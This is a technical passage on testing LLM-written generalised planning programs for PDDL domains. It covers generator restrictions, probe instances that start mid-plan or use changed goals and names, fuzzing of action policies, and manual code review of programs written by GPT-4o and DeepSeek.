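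Experts make mistakes in these lists. In *Verifinsta*, Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2026) describe a tool that checks whether an instance meets a domain's written conditions. They ran it on the competition's instances, using conditions they had earlier copied from the generators. In Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches for children, the tool rejected 127 of 188 instances. Most were rejected because the conditions wrongly tied the number of bread portions to the number of sandwiches, whereas the generator ties it to the number of children. After the correction, the tool still rejected seven Childsnack instances, along with five from Rovers and one from Floortile. All 13 were very small and seem to have been made at least partly by hand, so the benchmark contained a few instances that its generators would not produce.

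The same check works for a list written in plain sentences, since every instance in the test set should satisfy every entry. It catches entries that are too strict but not restrictions missing from the list, because the test instances still satisfy the entries that are there. An omission goes unnoticed until someone rereads the code or generates instances from the list. Anyone proving in Lean that a program is complete also needs these conditions as assumptions.

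### Whether a failure outside the generator counts

Suppose a Ferry program solves every instance the generator produces but fails when a car starts aboard the ferry. Researchers differ on whether they describe this as a fault.

The first reason to call this a fault is the instructions. Silver and colleagues tell the model that there is a simple strategy for "all tasks in this domain", and their stated aim is a program that produces plans for other tasks in the domain. The model does not see the generator's code, but it does see a domain file in which a car is aboard after every `board` action. A human programmer who received that file and those instructions would have left something out if their code worked only when the ferry started empty. Models do sometimes handle unusual starting states. The Blocksworld program that DeepSeek wrote for Stein and colleagues first puts down any block that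 is in the hand at the start, even though Blocksworld instances normally start with the hand empty.

However, the model also sees example instances, all of which have an empty ferry and goals only about cars. It can reasonably take these examples as showing what "all" covers, especially since "all" cannot mean everything a domain file allows. A domain file for stacking blocks, for example, allows blocks stacked in circles. *The Universal PDDL Domain* (2024) gives an extreme case, a domain file so general that every planning problem from any other domain is an instance of it. A program for "all tasks" in that domain would have to be a general-purpose planner. Uniform instances also help make generalised plans possible. Grundke and colleagues point out that such plans typically exploit shared properties of the initial states and a similar structure in the goals.

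Stein and Hoffmann take different positions in two papers. *Improved Generalized Planning* measures the programs against the generators and concludes that many of the best programs "generalize to the entire domain". The later paper, written with Müller, calls it a bug that the Satellite program can fail when an instrument is already on, although it traces the failure to examples that never included that case.

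The arguments for the narrower reading explain why the model wrote the program it did, and they show that nobody should blame it for failing on nonsense. They are much less useful to the person who runs the program. A circular tower will never turn up in use, but a car aboard the ferry may. If the program fails on that input, the user has the same problem however reasonable the model's reading of the prompt was.

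Whether a failure outside the generator's restrictions counts depends on the program's intended use, so the user should ask whether that use guarantees each restriction. If it does, any claim about the program should state the restriction as a condition, and failures on instances that break it do not count. If the intended use can produce a legal, solvable instance that breaks the restriction, a failure on that instance counts, even though the generator never produces it. If nobody knows, it is safer to assume that the restriction can be broken.

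A ferry company can accept both of the main Ferry restrictions if it plans once each morning, starts with an empty ferry, and has no preference about where the ferry ends up. If the crew has to bring the ferry home at night, the goal must mention the ferry, and the second restriction no longer holds. A parcel firm that replans at noon will have packages in its trucks, a situation the Logistics generator never produces. Restrictions on names are the easiest to decide because PDDL attaches no meaning to the name of an ordinary object. A newspaper firm that calls its home base `depot` instead of `location-0` has the same problem to solve, so a program that fails because of the new name is wrong for any user who chooses their own names.

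Researchers who only want to compare language models on a benchmark can treat the generator's instances as the intended use. These failures then don't count against a program, as long as the researchers report only that it solves every instance a particular generator can produce, not that it solves Ferry in general.

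## Build probes with new start locations, goals and initial states

Each restriction on the list gives an idea for a probe, which is a legal and solvable instance that violates the restriction. For example, a probe might start with a car aboard the ferry or have a goal that mentions the ferry. If an instance is illegal or unsolvable, failure on it is not evidence of a fault in the program.

The simplest way to make a probe is to take an instance that the program already solves and change one thing. The original instance serves as a control, so if the program fails on the changed version, the change is almost certainly the cause. If a probe changes both the start and the goal, either could cause a failure, and one fault can hide another. "One thing" means one restriction, which may involve several atoms. For example, putting a car aboard the ferry changes three atoms, and leaving out any of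 these changes would make the state illegal.

It helps to keep a valid plan for the original instance, and the program itself can supply one. For most of the probes below, a small change to that plan solves the probe. If VAL accepts the new plan, the probe is solvable. Running this check also catches mistakes in writing the file.

### A different starting location

In Gripper, the generator always starts the robot in `room-0`. Replacing `(at-robby room-0)` with `(at-robby room-1)`, and changing nothing else, creates a probe with a new start location. The instance is legal because the robot is still in exactly one room. It is solvable because the domain file that Murray and colleagues print lets the robot move from any room to any other, so adding `(move room-1 room-0)` to the start of the old plan solves the probe.

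A program that hard-codes `room-0` returns a plan that begins in the wrong room. VAL rejects the plan at the first action that requires the robot to be in `room-0`.

The same change is riskier where movement goes only one way. Suppose a Spanner instance has three nuts at the gate and four spanners, two near the shed and two further along. If the man starts beyond the first two spanners, he can reach only the other two, and each tightens only one nut, so the instance is legal but unsolvable. A solvable probe needs at least as many spanners at or beyond the man's starting location as there are nuts.

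### A start partway through a plan

Many restrictions on the initial state stop holding once a plan is under way. A general way to build probes is therefore to execute the first *k* actions of a valid plan and use the resulting state as a new initial state with the same goal. The remaining actions still reach the goal, so the probe is solvable. Its initial state is also legal because it occurs in ordinary operation.

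The following example is derived from the Ferry rules, not from an experiment. Car c1 and the ferry are at l1, car c2 is at l2, and the cars have to swap places. Six actions are enough, and the table gives the state after each.

| *k* | Last action | Ferry | c1 | c2 | Can the generator start here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | at l1, empty | l1 | l2 | yes |
| 1 | `(board c1 l1)` | at l1, full | aboard | l2 | no |
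| 2 | `(sail l1 l2)` | at l2, full | aboard | l2 | no |
| 3 | `(debark c1 l2)` | at l2, empty | l2 | l2 | yes |
| 4 | `(board c2 l2)` | at l2, full | l2 | aboard | no |
| 5 | `(sail l2 l1)` | at l1, full | l2 | aboard | no |
| 6 | `(debark c2 l1)` | at l1, empty | l2 | l1 | yes, with the goal already met |

Cutting the plan after `(board c1 l1)` gives this probe:

```
(:objects l1 l2 c1 c2)
(:init (location l1) (location l2) (car c1) (car c2)
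       (not-eq l1 l2) (not-eq l2 l1)
       (at-ferry l1) (on c1) (at c2 l2))
(:goal (and (at c1 l2) (at c2 l1)))
```

The other five actions solve it. A cut after the third action would be useless, because Seipp and colleagues' generator can already produce the resulting state.

How a program fails on this probe depends on how it looks up c1's location. If it indexes a Python dictionary built from the `at` atoms, it crashes with a `KeyError` because c1 is missing. If the lookup returns `None` for missing entries, the program may print an action such as `(sail l1 None)`, which names an object that does not exist. If it skips cars without a location, it sails to l2 and tries to board c2 while the ferry is full, and VAL rejects that action.

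A program can also have code for a car that starts aboard the ferry and still fail. Suppose c1 starts aboard, and the program delivers it only when the loop reaches it. If the loop reaches c2 first, the program tries to board c2 while c1 is still on the ferry. The probe therefore has to run with each car first in the loop.

If a probe is made by cutting the program's own plan, it needs fewer actions than the original instance. A failure then means that the program solved an instance but not an easier one derived from it. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, a 2023 paper, builds tests on similar comparisons. If a policy does worse on the easier of two states, it has a bug in that state, and testers can detect this without working out the best plan.

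Cutting a plan partway through produces only start states that the plan visits. In Müller and colleagues' Satellite instances, every satellite starts with an instrument on. A plan that finishes with one satellite and switches its instrument off before using the next never reaches such a state. The tester can create one by switching on one instrument per satellite. The probe is solvable because switching the instruments off again restores the original state, and the old plan works from there.

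Automatic legality checks need care because they may contain the restriction that the probe is meant to break. Müller and colleagues based their checks partly on the rules implicit in the competition's generators. If a check requires the ferry to start empty, it rejects every probe that starts with a car aboard.

### Random walks and unsolvable states

Researchers who test neural networks for planning automate a similar construction. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing technique that repeatedly modifies an input to try to provoke an error, to test action policies, which choose the next action based on the current state. The fuzzer's pool of states initially contains only the initial state. The fuzzer repeatedly picks a state from the pool, executes one to five random actions, and adds the resulting state, until the pool has 200 states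 or time runs out. The researchers then run the policy from each of these states, with the goal unchanged.

Random actions aren't chosen to keep the goal reachable, so some of the states they lead to may be unsolvable. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore count a failure as a bug only if some other policy would do better from the same state. This is easy to show in domains where every action can be undone, because a policy can always return to the initial state, which is solvable. For three domains with dead ends, they wrote special solvability tests.

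Without those tests, a tester who counted every failure as a bug would have been wrong about nearly all of them in three domains. In Spanner, the pools averaged 143 states per instance. The policy solved about three of these, and the rest were unsolvable. In Floortile, where robots paint a floor and can trap themselves, only 4.6% of the states on which the policy failed were solvable. In a Blocksworld variant with dead ends, the figure was 1.1%.

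The fuzzer had already filtered out the states that a quick check could identify as unsolvable. That check treats actions as never making anything false and discards a state if the goal is unreachable even then. Müller and colleagues apply a similar check to generated instances and warn that an instance can pass it and still be unsolvable. In Spanner, for example, an instance with one spanner and ten nuts passes because the spanner is never used up if actions never make anything false.

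If a probe has no known plan, it is safest to run a search-based planner on it. AIProbe (2025), a method for testing autonomous agents, does this for every task it generates, to distinguish the agent's errors from failures on unsolvable tasks. The probe is usable if the planner finds a plan. If the planner runs out of time, the tester still doesn't know whether the probe is solvable and should make it smaller. Shrinking the probe is rarely a problem, because most restrictions can be broken with only a few objects.

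Fuzzing found real bugs. In ordinary Blocksworld, the policy solved every instance from its original starting state but failed on 8.5% of the states that unbiased random walks produced, all of which were solvable. The failure rate rose to 64.4% when the walks favored states from which the policy needed many steps.

*New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, 2024) introduces three new methods for steering the walks. They favor states from which the policy nearly goes in a circle, takes a detour, or fails to get steadily closer to the goal. At least one new method found more bugs than either older method in 12 of 18 combinations of domain and network type, but often only slightly more. Versions that used exact distances, and could in theory identify every bug, were not much better in practice. Eisenhut and colleagues doubt that further steering methods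 would add much.

These failure rates do not apply to Python programs. A policy receives the current state before every action, so it regularly has to handle a car aboard the ferry, whereas a generalised plan receives only the initial state and may have no code for that case. If the tester knows which restrictions to break, a few deliberate cuts are probably a better use of time than hundreds of random walks. Random walks are more useful for finding restrictions missing from the list.

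### A different goal

Fuzzing doesn't change the goal, so testing for restrictions on goals requires separate probes. You can build them in a similar way, by taking a valid plan, finding a fact that is true in its final state, and adding that fact to the goal. The same plan achieves the new goal, so the probe is solvable.

The example of the two cars that swap places, again worked out from the rules, shows why it matters which fact is added to the goal. The six-action plan ends with the ferry at l1, so we could add `(at-ferry l1)`. Suppose a program ignores every goal atom that is not about a car. Whether it meets the new goal then depends only on the order of its loop. If it moves c1 first, it finishes by delivering c2 to l1, and the ferry happens to be in the right place. If it moves c2 first, it finishes by delivering c1 to l2, and the ferry is in the wrong place.

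A third location removes the luck. Add l3, where no car starts or has to go, with its `location` and `not-eq` atoms. Then add one action, `(sail l1 l3)`, to the end of the plan and put the ferry's new position in the goal:

```
(:goal (and (at c1 l2) (at c2 l1) (at-ferry l3)))
```

A program that sails only to fetch and deliver cars never visits l3, so it fails in either order. Every action it returns is valid, but VAL reports an unmet goal. The control is the same instance without the ferry goal. If the program solves it, the extra location did not cause the failure. Some programs will crash instead, because they expect every goal atom to name a car and a location, and `(at-ferry l3)` names only a location.

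A probe can also leave some cars out of the goal. The Ferry generator gives every car a destination, but *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) describes the goal of the domain as getting "a subset of the cars" to their places. A solvable instance stays solvable when c1's destination is removed, because every plan for the old goal also achieves the smaller one. A program that looks up a destination for each car will crash when it reaches c1.

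A goal that leaves a car on the ferry takes more thought. Adding `(on c1)` to the original goal makes it impossible, since c1 would have to be aboard and at l2 at the same time. Replacing c1's destination works:

```
(:goal (and (on c1) (at c2 l1)))
```

The ferry can sail to l2, board c2, sail back, debark c2 and then board c1. It has to board c1 last because there is no room for c2 once c1 is aboard. Even a program with code for `on` goals will fail if it boards c1 first. This kind of goal therefore requires a change of strategy, while a goal that the ferry end up at l3 requires only one more action at the end.

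### Object names, input order and connections

Replacing each ordinary object's name with a new one throughout the instance tests whether a program relies on names. Making the same replacements in the old plan gives a plan for the probe. The names of predicates and actions must stay the same because the program needs them to read the instance and write its plan. The names of any objects mentioned in the domain file, such as the kitchen in Childsnack, must also stay the same.

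Meaningless names often crash programs that extract information from names. In Miconic, a program may find a floor's building by splitting the floor's name at the hyphen, which fails for a floor called `x17`. Swapping existing names between buildings is a harsher test, because the names still have the right form but now indicate the wrong building. The program then runs without crashing and may send a lift to a floor in another building, which VAL rejects as an invalid action.

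Changing the input order does not break any restriction, since the instance stays the same, but some faults appear only in certain orders. Stein and colleagues require a program to pass four random orders. This will usually catch a program that fails in half of all orders, since it has only a 6% chance of passing all four, but it often misses rarer failures. If a program with ten cars fails only when one particular car comes first, it has a 66% chance of passing four random orders. With 30 orders, the chance drops to 4%. Small probes run in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to stop at four.

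By default, Python can put the same set of names in a different order each time it starts, and renaming can also change the order. A failure after renaming may therefore be caused by the order rather than the new names. It helps to run the control under many orders first, and to record Python's hash seed, the number that determines the order, so that others can reproduce the failure.

Cutting a plan never changes connections such as roads, so connections need separate probes. Adding a road leaves the old plan valid unless some action requires that there be no road. Removing a road also leaves the plan valid if the plan does not use it. Roads in Transport normally run both ways, so the tester should remove both directions to avoid creating a one-way street. In Hiking, the hiker may leave the marked trail, so erasing the trail mark from one cell does not block the old route, but a program that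 looks for the next marked cell may then search forever.

In Ferry, deleting `(not-eq l1 l2)` is not a valid way to build this probe. It stops the ferry from sailing from l1 to l2, as closing the route would, but `not-eq` means that two locations are different, and l1 and l2 still are. A valid test of closed routes would need a domain file with a separate predicate for them.

### What the failures look like

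A probe needs the validator as much as an ordinary test does, because many wrong programs finish without a sign of trouble. For each final program that failed on at least one evaluation task, Stein and colleagues recorded how it failed.

| Failure | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Python exception | 23% | 18% |
| Timeout | 14% | 15% |
| Invalid action | 37% | 35% |
| Unmet goal | 27% | 32% |

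Invalid actions and unmet goals make up about two thirds of both models' failures on ordinary evaluation tasks. The mix may be different for probes.

The type of failure also gives a first hint about the cause. An exception shows which line failed on the new input. A timeout on an instance with two cars almost certainly means an endless loop, and Silver and colleagues found that nearly all the timeouts they saw came from faulty logic, not from slow but correct programs. If an action is invalid because it lacks a precondition that some action could have made true, as with `empty-ferry`, the program has probably tracked the state incorrectly. If no action could have made the precondition true, as with a road or a building's floor, the program probably has the map wrong or relies on a name. An unmet goal after a series of valid actions usually means that the program ignored part of the goal.

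### Renaming the domain before the program exists

Researchers also run a different renaming experiment, in which they change the names in the domain file and have the language model write a new program for it. This tests the procedure that writes programs rather than any finished program, because each version of the domain gets its own program.

Stein and colleagues did this for seven domains with GPT-4o. In the reworded versions, everything gets a new name that still makes sense, so Ferry becomes a squirrel that jumps between trees and carries one nut at a time. In the anonymised versions, the names are numbered labels such as `action_1`. The table gives average coverage over three runs.

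| Domain | Original | Reworded | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ferry | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Gripper | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Heavy (packing a box, heaviest item first) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hiking | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Miconic | 68% | 67% | 33% |
| Spanner | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Average | 76% | 76% | 35% |

Stein and colleagues conclude from the reworded domains that the models do more than repeat solutions from their training data. The equal averages support this, although results in individual domains changed a lot in both directions. Each domain had three runs, so one more or one fewer success changes its result by 33 points. The rise in Hiking and the falls in Gripper and Spanner may therefore be due to chance.

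The drop for anonymised domains is too large and too widespread to dismiss in this way, and it agrees with earlier results. When Silver and colleagues removed the names from their versions of the same seven domains, GPT-4's average fell from 62% to 4%. Meaningful names evidently help a model work out a strategy. But the finished Ferry program may still work perfectly when someone renames its cars, and only the object-name probe can show whether it does.

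In Miconic, one of the three anonymised runs produced a program that solved every evaluation task. Floor names in these runs did not include the building, so the model can write a Miconic program that finds the right lift without reading the building from a floor's name.

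## Read the program for its assumptions

Reading the code can show what a program does on every instance that runs the same lines, while a probe shows what it does on only one. Reading also sometimes reveals a restriction that nobody noticed in the generator. It is practical here because the programs are short and written in ordinary Python. Stein and colleagues print two of DeepSeek's programs in full, one for Gripper and one for Blocksworld, and each has fewer than 90 lines. Müller and colleagues note that methods based on machine learning often lack interpretability, so reading is much less useful for neural networks.

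### What to look for

The function receives the objects, the atoms of the initial state and the atoms of the goal, so a sensible first step is to check which of these it uses. For each predicate in the domain file, you can search for its name in the code that reads the initial state and in the code that reads the goal. If a Ferry program never checks the goal for `at-ferry`, no goal atom about the ferry's location can affect the plan. The results form a table with the same layout as the one for the Ferry generator, and it is worth comparing the two. A kind of atom that the generator never produces and the code never reads is a good candidate for a probe.

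Fixed names are easy to search for. They appear as object names in quotation marks, or as code that splits a name, as in the Miconic programs that work out a floor's building from its name. A less obvious case is GPT-4o's Transport program, which looks for a truck whose capacity is not `capacity-0`. Capacity levels are ordinary objects, so a user may call the lowest one `full`, and the check then accepts every truck. This should not matter on most instances, because the trucks start with room and the program delivers each package before picking up the next. A probe for this fault must both rename the lowest capacity level and include a truck with no room. Instances with only one of these changes serve as controls.

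Before its main loop, the code usually sets some variables, such as the robot's position. Each value should come from an atom in the initial state. If the code instead hard-codes the place where the robot started in every example, the probe is an instance where the robot starts somewhere else.

Branches with no alternative are also worth checking, such as an `if` without an `else`, a dictionary lookup without a default, or a loop that ends only when it finds something. For each one, the reader can work out which instance would make the condition false or leave the entry missing. GPT-4o's Hiking program, for example, chooses its next step by looking for an adjacent cell on the marked trail, so it should be tested on the probe with a trail mark erased.

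Finally, results can depend on the order in which a program goes through a set. GPT-4o's Satellite program loops over the goal atoms, which arrive as a Python set, and switches each instrument off after taking an image, which frees the satellite's power for the next one. If an instrument is already on at the start, the program may succeed when it uses that instrument first and fail when it first tries another one on the same satellite. This is another probe to run with the goals in many orders.

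When a program is built around a loop, it also helps to ask what is true at the start of each pass. The code will probably handle an unusual initial state if that state looks like the start of an ordinary later pass. The Gripper and Blocksworld programs differ in this respect.

### The Gripper program, line by line

In Gripper, picking up a ball deletes the ball's `at` atom, which gives its room, and the gripper's `free` atom, as the domain file in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) shows. A ball that starts in a gripper therefore has a `carry` atom but no `at` atom.

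DeepSeek's program first goes through the initial state. It records the robot's room, builds a dictionary of the balls' rooms, and makes a list of the free grippers. It then collects each ball that has an `at` atom in the goal, along with its target room.

| Predicate | Does the code use it from the initial state? | Does the code use it from the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| `at-robby` | yes | no |
| `at` | yes | yes |
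| `free` | yes | no |
| `carry` | no | no |
| `gripper` | no (it makes a list of grippers but never consults it) | no |

The main loop handles one ball at a time. It looks up the ball's room in the dictionary and skips the ball if it is already in its target room. Otherwise the robot moves to the ball if necessary, picks it up with the first gripper on the free list, moves to the target room and drops it. The gripper then goes to the back of the list, so the robot alternates between its two grippers but never carries two balls at once.

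The trace gives a prediction for each of several probes. Each probe in the table starts from an ordinary instance in which at least one ball has to move and every ball named in the goal goes to the same room.

| Change to the instance | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| The robot starts in another room | Solved |
| One gripper starts with a ball that the goal does not mention | Solved |
| Both grippers start with balls that the goal does not mention | Failure |
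| A gripper starts with a ball that has a target room | Crash with a `KeyError` |
| The robot must finish in the balls' target room | Solved |
| The robot must finish in any other room | Unmet goal |
| A ball on the floor must finish in a gripper | Unmet goal |

The program crashes at the lookup `ball_locations[ball]` because a carried ball has no entry. Reordering the goal atoms does not help, because the loop eventually reaches that ball.

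If the goal does not mention the carried ball, the loop never looks it up. The occupied gripper is not on the free list, so the program uses the other one and leaves the carried ball alone. The program fails if both grippers are full, because it checks `if free_grippers:` before picking up a ball and has no code for freeing a gripper. If the lines that carry and drop the ball are inside that `if` block, the program silently skips the ball and VAL reports an unmet goal. If they come after the block, Python stops with an error because `gripper` has no value yet. The program that Murray and colleagues print for Gripper has a similar test, `if free_gripper:`.

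A program can meet a goal for the robot's final position by luck, as with the ferry's. This one ignores `at-robby` in the goal but always finishes in the room where it dropped the last ball, so the probe's `at-robby` goal should specify a different room.

The trace also supports a short proof that the program works for any number of balls and rooms. Assume three conditions:

1. Every ball in the goal has a room in the initial state.
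2. At least one gripper is free.
3. The goal contains only rooms for balls.

At the start of each pass through the loop, the program's records of the robot's room, the goal balls' rooms and the free grippers match the real state. If the ball is already in place, the pass changes nothing. Otherwise it moves only that ball to its target room, and at the end the records still match and the same grippers are free. By induction, the records are correct on every pass, and after the last one every ball in the goal is in its target room. This holds for any number of balls and any starting room for the robot. It holds even if the balls have different target rooms, which never happens in the generated problems.

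The three conditions come close to marking where the program fails. Breaking the first always causes a crash. Breaking the second causes a failure whenever a ball has to move. Breaking the third causes a failure unless the final state happens to satisfy the extra goal.

The proof also relies on the robot being able to move freely between rooms. In the domain file from *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, some rooms can be locked, and the robot can leave a locked room but not enter one. Suppose the robot starts in a locked room with two balls that belong elsewhere. It can solve the instance by carrying both out at once, but DeepSeek's program would take the first ball out and then try to go back for the second, which the lock prevents. The original domain has no locks, so this is not a fault in the original program, but anyone who changes the domain file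 has to read the program again.

### The Blocksworld program and the block in the hand

DeepSeek's Blocksworld program puts every block on the table, then builds the goal's towers from the bottom up.

The first phase loops as long as any block is not on the table. If the hand holds a block, the program puts it down. If the hand is empty, the program takes the top block off a tower. That block is still in the hand when the next pass begins, so every second pass starts with a full hand, and any instance with a tower runs the code for that case. An instance that starts with a block in the hand looks just like one of those passes, so the program handles it correctly.

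In Gripper, by contrast, the program drops each ball before it starts the next pass. It never leaves a ball in a gripper at the start of a pass, so it has no code for that situation. The example instances for both programs have the same kind of gap, but only the Blocksworld strategy happened to cover it. The model could write both programs without accounting for unusual starts.

The goal is another matter. The Blocksworld program reads only the `on` atoms there, although the domain has four other predicates that could appear.

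| Goal atom | Does the code read it? | Is it true at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| `(on a b)` | yes | yes, because the program builds it |
| `(ontable a)` | no | yes, because every block without an `on` goal stays on the table |
| `(clear a)` | no | yes, because the program stacks only what the goal asks for |
| `(handempty)` | no | yes, always |
| `(holding a)` | no | no, never |

The answers in the last column assume that the goal is achievable. Three of the four ignored predicates do no harm, because the strategy makes those atoms true anyway. A predicate missing from the code is therefore only a possible fault, and the reader has to work out the final state to confirm it.

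The program fails on every instance whose goal is to hold a block, because both phases leave the hand empty. It fails even when the hand already holds that block at the start and an empty plan would be correct, because it puts the block down and never picks it up again. The program cannot meet this goal by chance, as it can with the robot's position in Gripper, so a single probe will expose the fault.

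One branch is harmless, though it looks suspicious. If no top block is available during the first phase, the program leaves the loop with some blocks still off the table. This cannot happen in a legal state with an empty hand, because every tower has a top block. It can happen if blocks rest on each other in a circle, but such a state breaks a legality constraint, and no program could solve it.

### Stein and colleagues' review of their own programs

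Stein and colleagues read programs from 12 domains for GPT-4o and 14 for DeepSeek, all from the setting with five initial programs. They then judged that their programs with perfect coverage solve everything the generators can produce.

Their reasoning is close to the Gripper proof above, but less formal. Most of the programs loop over the goal atoms, or over the objects in them, and produce a short piece of plan for each. If that piece is right in every relevant case, such as when a truck is already beside the package and when it isn't, a larger instance only adds passes through the loop.

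They also considered solvable instances that the generators cannot produce. They describe the GPT-4o programs domain by domain and say that their observations for DeepSeek were similar.

| Domain | Goals on which programs fail | Other conditions on which programs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The deliverer must finish in a certain place | The deliverer starts away from the home base (two of three programs) |
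| Ferry | The ferry must finish in a certain place, or a car must finish aboard | A car starts aboard |
| Gripper | The robot must finish in a certain room | A gripper starts with a ball |
| Grippers (several robots) | A robot must finish in a certain room | A gripper starts with a ball |
| Heavy | An object must stay out of the box | |
| Hiking | | The trail has a gap, or misses the start or the target |
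| Logistics | A vehicle must finish in a certain place, or a package must finish inside one | A package starts in a vehicle |
| Miconic | A lift must finish on a certain floor | Floor names do not include the building |
| Satellite | | An instrument starts switched on (fails in some orders) |
| Spanner | The man must finish in a certain place | Some nuts are not at the gate, or the man needs a route other than the direct one |
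| Transport | A vehicle must finish in a certain place, or a package must finish inside one | A package starts in a truck |
| Visitall | The robot must finish in a certain cell | |

All 12 domains have at least one failure. In nine, the programs fail when the goal fixes the final position of the agent or a vehicle. In six, they fail on some initial states with something already loaded, carried or switched on. Five domains have both problems, so the two kinds of probe together would expose a failure in ten domains, all except Heavy and Hiking. These probes are a good place to start when time is short.

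None of the failures comes from an instance's size, only from its form.

Turning an entry in this table into a probe can still take some care. In Heavy, the program packs every object, and the review lists goals that require some object to stay unpacked. To test this, the probe has to explicitly forbid packing an object. If the goal just left the object out, the program would pack it anyway and still satisfy the goal.

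Delivery is the most informative entry because its three programs differ. In every generated instance, the deliverer and the newspapers start at `location-0`, so the examples given to the model do not distinguish between the name `location-0`, the place with the newspapers, and the place where the deliverer starts.

All three programs find the home base from the initial state, so they still work if it is a different location. Two of them then set the deliverer's starting position to the home base without checking where the deliverer is. If the deliverer starts elsewhere, they leave out the trip to the base, and the plan is invalid. The third program handles this case. None of them can handle a goal for the deliverer's final position.

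All three programs had perfect coverage, so neither the debugging tasks nor the evaluation tasks could distinguish them, but a single probe with a different starting location can. A newspaper firm whose deliverers start from home should use the third program, but it would have no reason to choose that program from the test scores alone. A review applies only to the program reviewed, because the same model, using the same procedure on the same domain, produced programs with different limits.

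### How far to trust a manual review

Stein and colleagues predicted the failures in the table by reading the code, and report no test runs for them. Müller and colleagues later confirmed the one in Satellite. Most of the others would take a few minutes to check, since each needs only a small instance and a run of VAL.

At least one entry seems too strong. According to the review, the Spanner program fails if the goal gives a final location for the man. But in generated instances, all the nuts are at the gate and the path there is one-way, so a man who has tightened a nut cannot leave. The gate is therefore the only final location that makes the instance solvable, and the program already ends there. Unless the extra goal atom makes it crash, the program should solve every solvable instance with such a goal, and fail only if something else also changes, such as the path running both ways.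 If we count only failures caused by a single change, the nine domains with position goals would become eight.

Omissions from the review are more worrying, because readers get no sign that anything is wrong. The review mentions the Transport program's check for `capacity-0` when describing the program, but not when listing its failures. For Visitall, the review names a goal for the robot's final position as the only cause of failure. But the program backtracks when it reaches a cell with no unvisited neighbours. If it does this by retracing its steps, it needs every connection to run both ways, and a one-way connection could make it fail. The reviewers considered the direction of connections in Spanner, but they don't list it as a cause of failure in Visitall.

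The write-up also has small errors. The Miconic entry refers to "all three" programs with full coverage, but the average over the three runs was 68%, so at most two can have had full coverage. The appendix names the second model as DeepSeek-R1, but the experiments used DeepSeek-V3.2. Neither error affects a conclusion, but both show that these entries were checked less than the computer-generated coverage figures.

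The researchers who built the system also reviewed its programs. They knew the domains and generators well, and they published a list of their own programs' faults, which is a sign of candour. An outside reader would be most useful for checking the favorable finding, that every program solves everything its generator can produce, because it covers infinitely many instances, whereas a single instance is enough to establish a failure. The test results give this finding some support, since a plain coding mistake would probably have shown up on dozens of tasks. The programs are in the paper's supplementary material, so others can repeat the review.

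Researchers have made similar claims more rigorous by proving them. *Scaling-up Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search with Landmarks* (2022) proves that a Gripper program works for any number of balls, although the search algorithm that found it used instances with 2 to 11. The program picks up a ball in room A, moves to room B, drops the ball and returns to room A, so it can repeat the same steps for each remaining ball.

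The proof assumes that the robot starts in room A, as it did in every training instance. The tutorial *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan* (Geffner and Bonet, 2026) gives another Gripper policy, which first moves the robot to room A if it is in room B. Both policies work for any number of balls, but the second has a step for starting in room B, which the first policy's proof does not cover. A proof therefore has to state which instances it covers. In their later paper, Stein and colleagues do this with formal conditions on the initial state and goal, and have a computer check the proof.

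Nobody has measured what share of a program's faults a manual review misses. Two people who read the same program separately can roughly estimate how many they missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the first reader finds six faults and the second finds four, three of which the first also found. The second reader found half of the first reader's faults, so she probably finds about half of all faults. If her four are about half of the total, the program has about eight. The two readers found seven different faults between them, so they probably missed about one. This estimate tends to be too low, because readers often find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones.

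A language model can serve as one of the readers, but its opinion should not be the final test. Stein and colleagues check plans with VAL partly because of a 2025 result that letting a model judge its own output on reasoning problems can make performance worse. Newer models may be better judges, but an external check works for code review either way. If the model suspects a fault, the tester builds the probe and runs it, so a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. If the model finds no faults, the tester has nothing to run, and the model's answer is no better evidence than the opinion of a human reader whose error rate is unknown.

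## Measure coverage on chosen kinds of instance

A failing probe proves that a program has a fault, and the code usually shows which condition triggers it. Anyone deciding whether to use the program also needs to know how often it fails under that condition. For example, whether the Satellite program fails when an instrument starts switched on depends on the order in which it takes the images, so one run of one probe could pass or fail. Estimating the failure rate takes many instances that meet the condition but differ in other ways.

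The usual generator cannot supply instances of the chosen kind if it never produces them. Even if it sometimes does, filtering its output may be impractical. Suppose a tester wants Miconic instances in which every passenger travels upwards. If each passenger is equally likely to go up or down, only about one in a million instances with 20 passengers will qualify. The tester therefore needs a generator designed to produce such instances directly.

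Such a generator is sometimes easy to write by hand. For Satellite, a few lines of code can switch on one random instrument per satellite in an ordinary instance. Conditions that relate several parts of an instance take more work, and each new condition needs another program. Müller and colleagues have a language model write these programs.

### What the language model receives

The model's input is the domain file, a set of legality tests and, if the tester wants a particular subset, one or more formulas. The legality tests, which reject instances that make no sense, are Python code. The subset formulas are quicker to edit for each new experiment. The one for Satellite is a single line:

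```
(forall (?s - satellite) (not (power_avail ?s)))
```

The formula requires that no satellite has power available at the start. The legality tests must then ensure that any satellite without available power is powering an instrument. Otherwise, a satellite with no power and nothing switched on would also satisfy the formula, and it could never take an image. An earlier version of the method had no legality tests, so Müller and colleagues had to state in the formula itself that an instrument was on.

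The model writes a Python program that takes an object count and a random seed and returns an instance of that size, or nothing if none exists. The prompt also asks for instances that cover as much of the permitted range as possible.

### Testing and correcting the generator

Four classes of test check the result.

| Class of bug | What the tests check |
|---|---|
| Code | The generator loads, runs without an error and finishes in time |
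| Instance file | The file is readable PDDL and has the requested number of objects |
| Quality | The initial state does not already meet the goal, and the instance passes a quick solvability check |
| Constraint | The instance passes the legality tests and satisfies the subset formulas |

The tests run in this order and stop after a code or file bug, because there is then no usable instance to examine.

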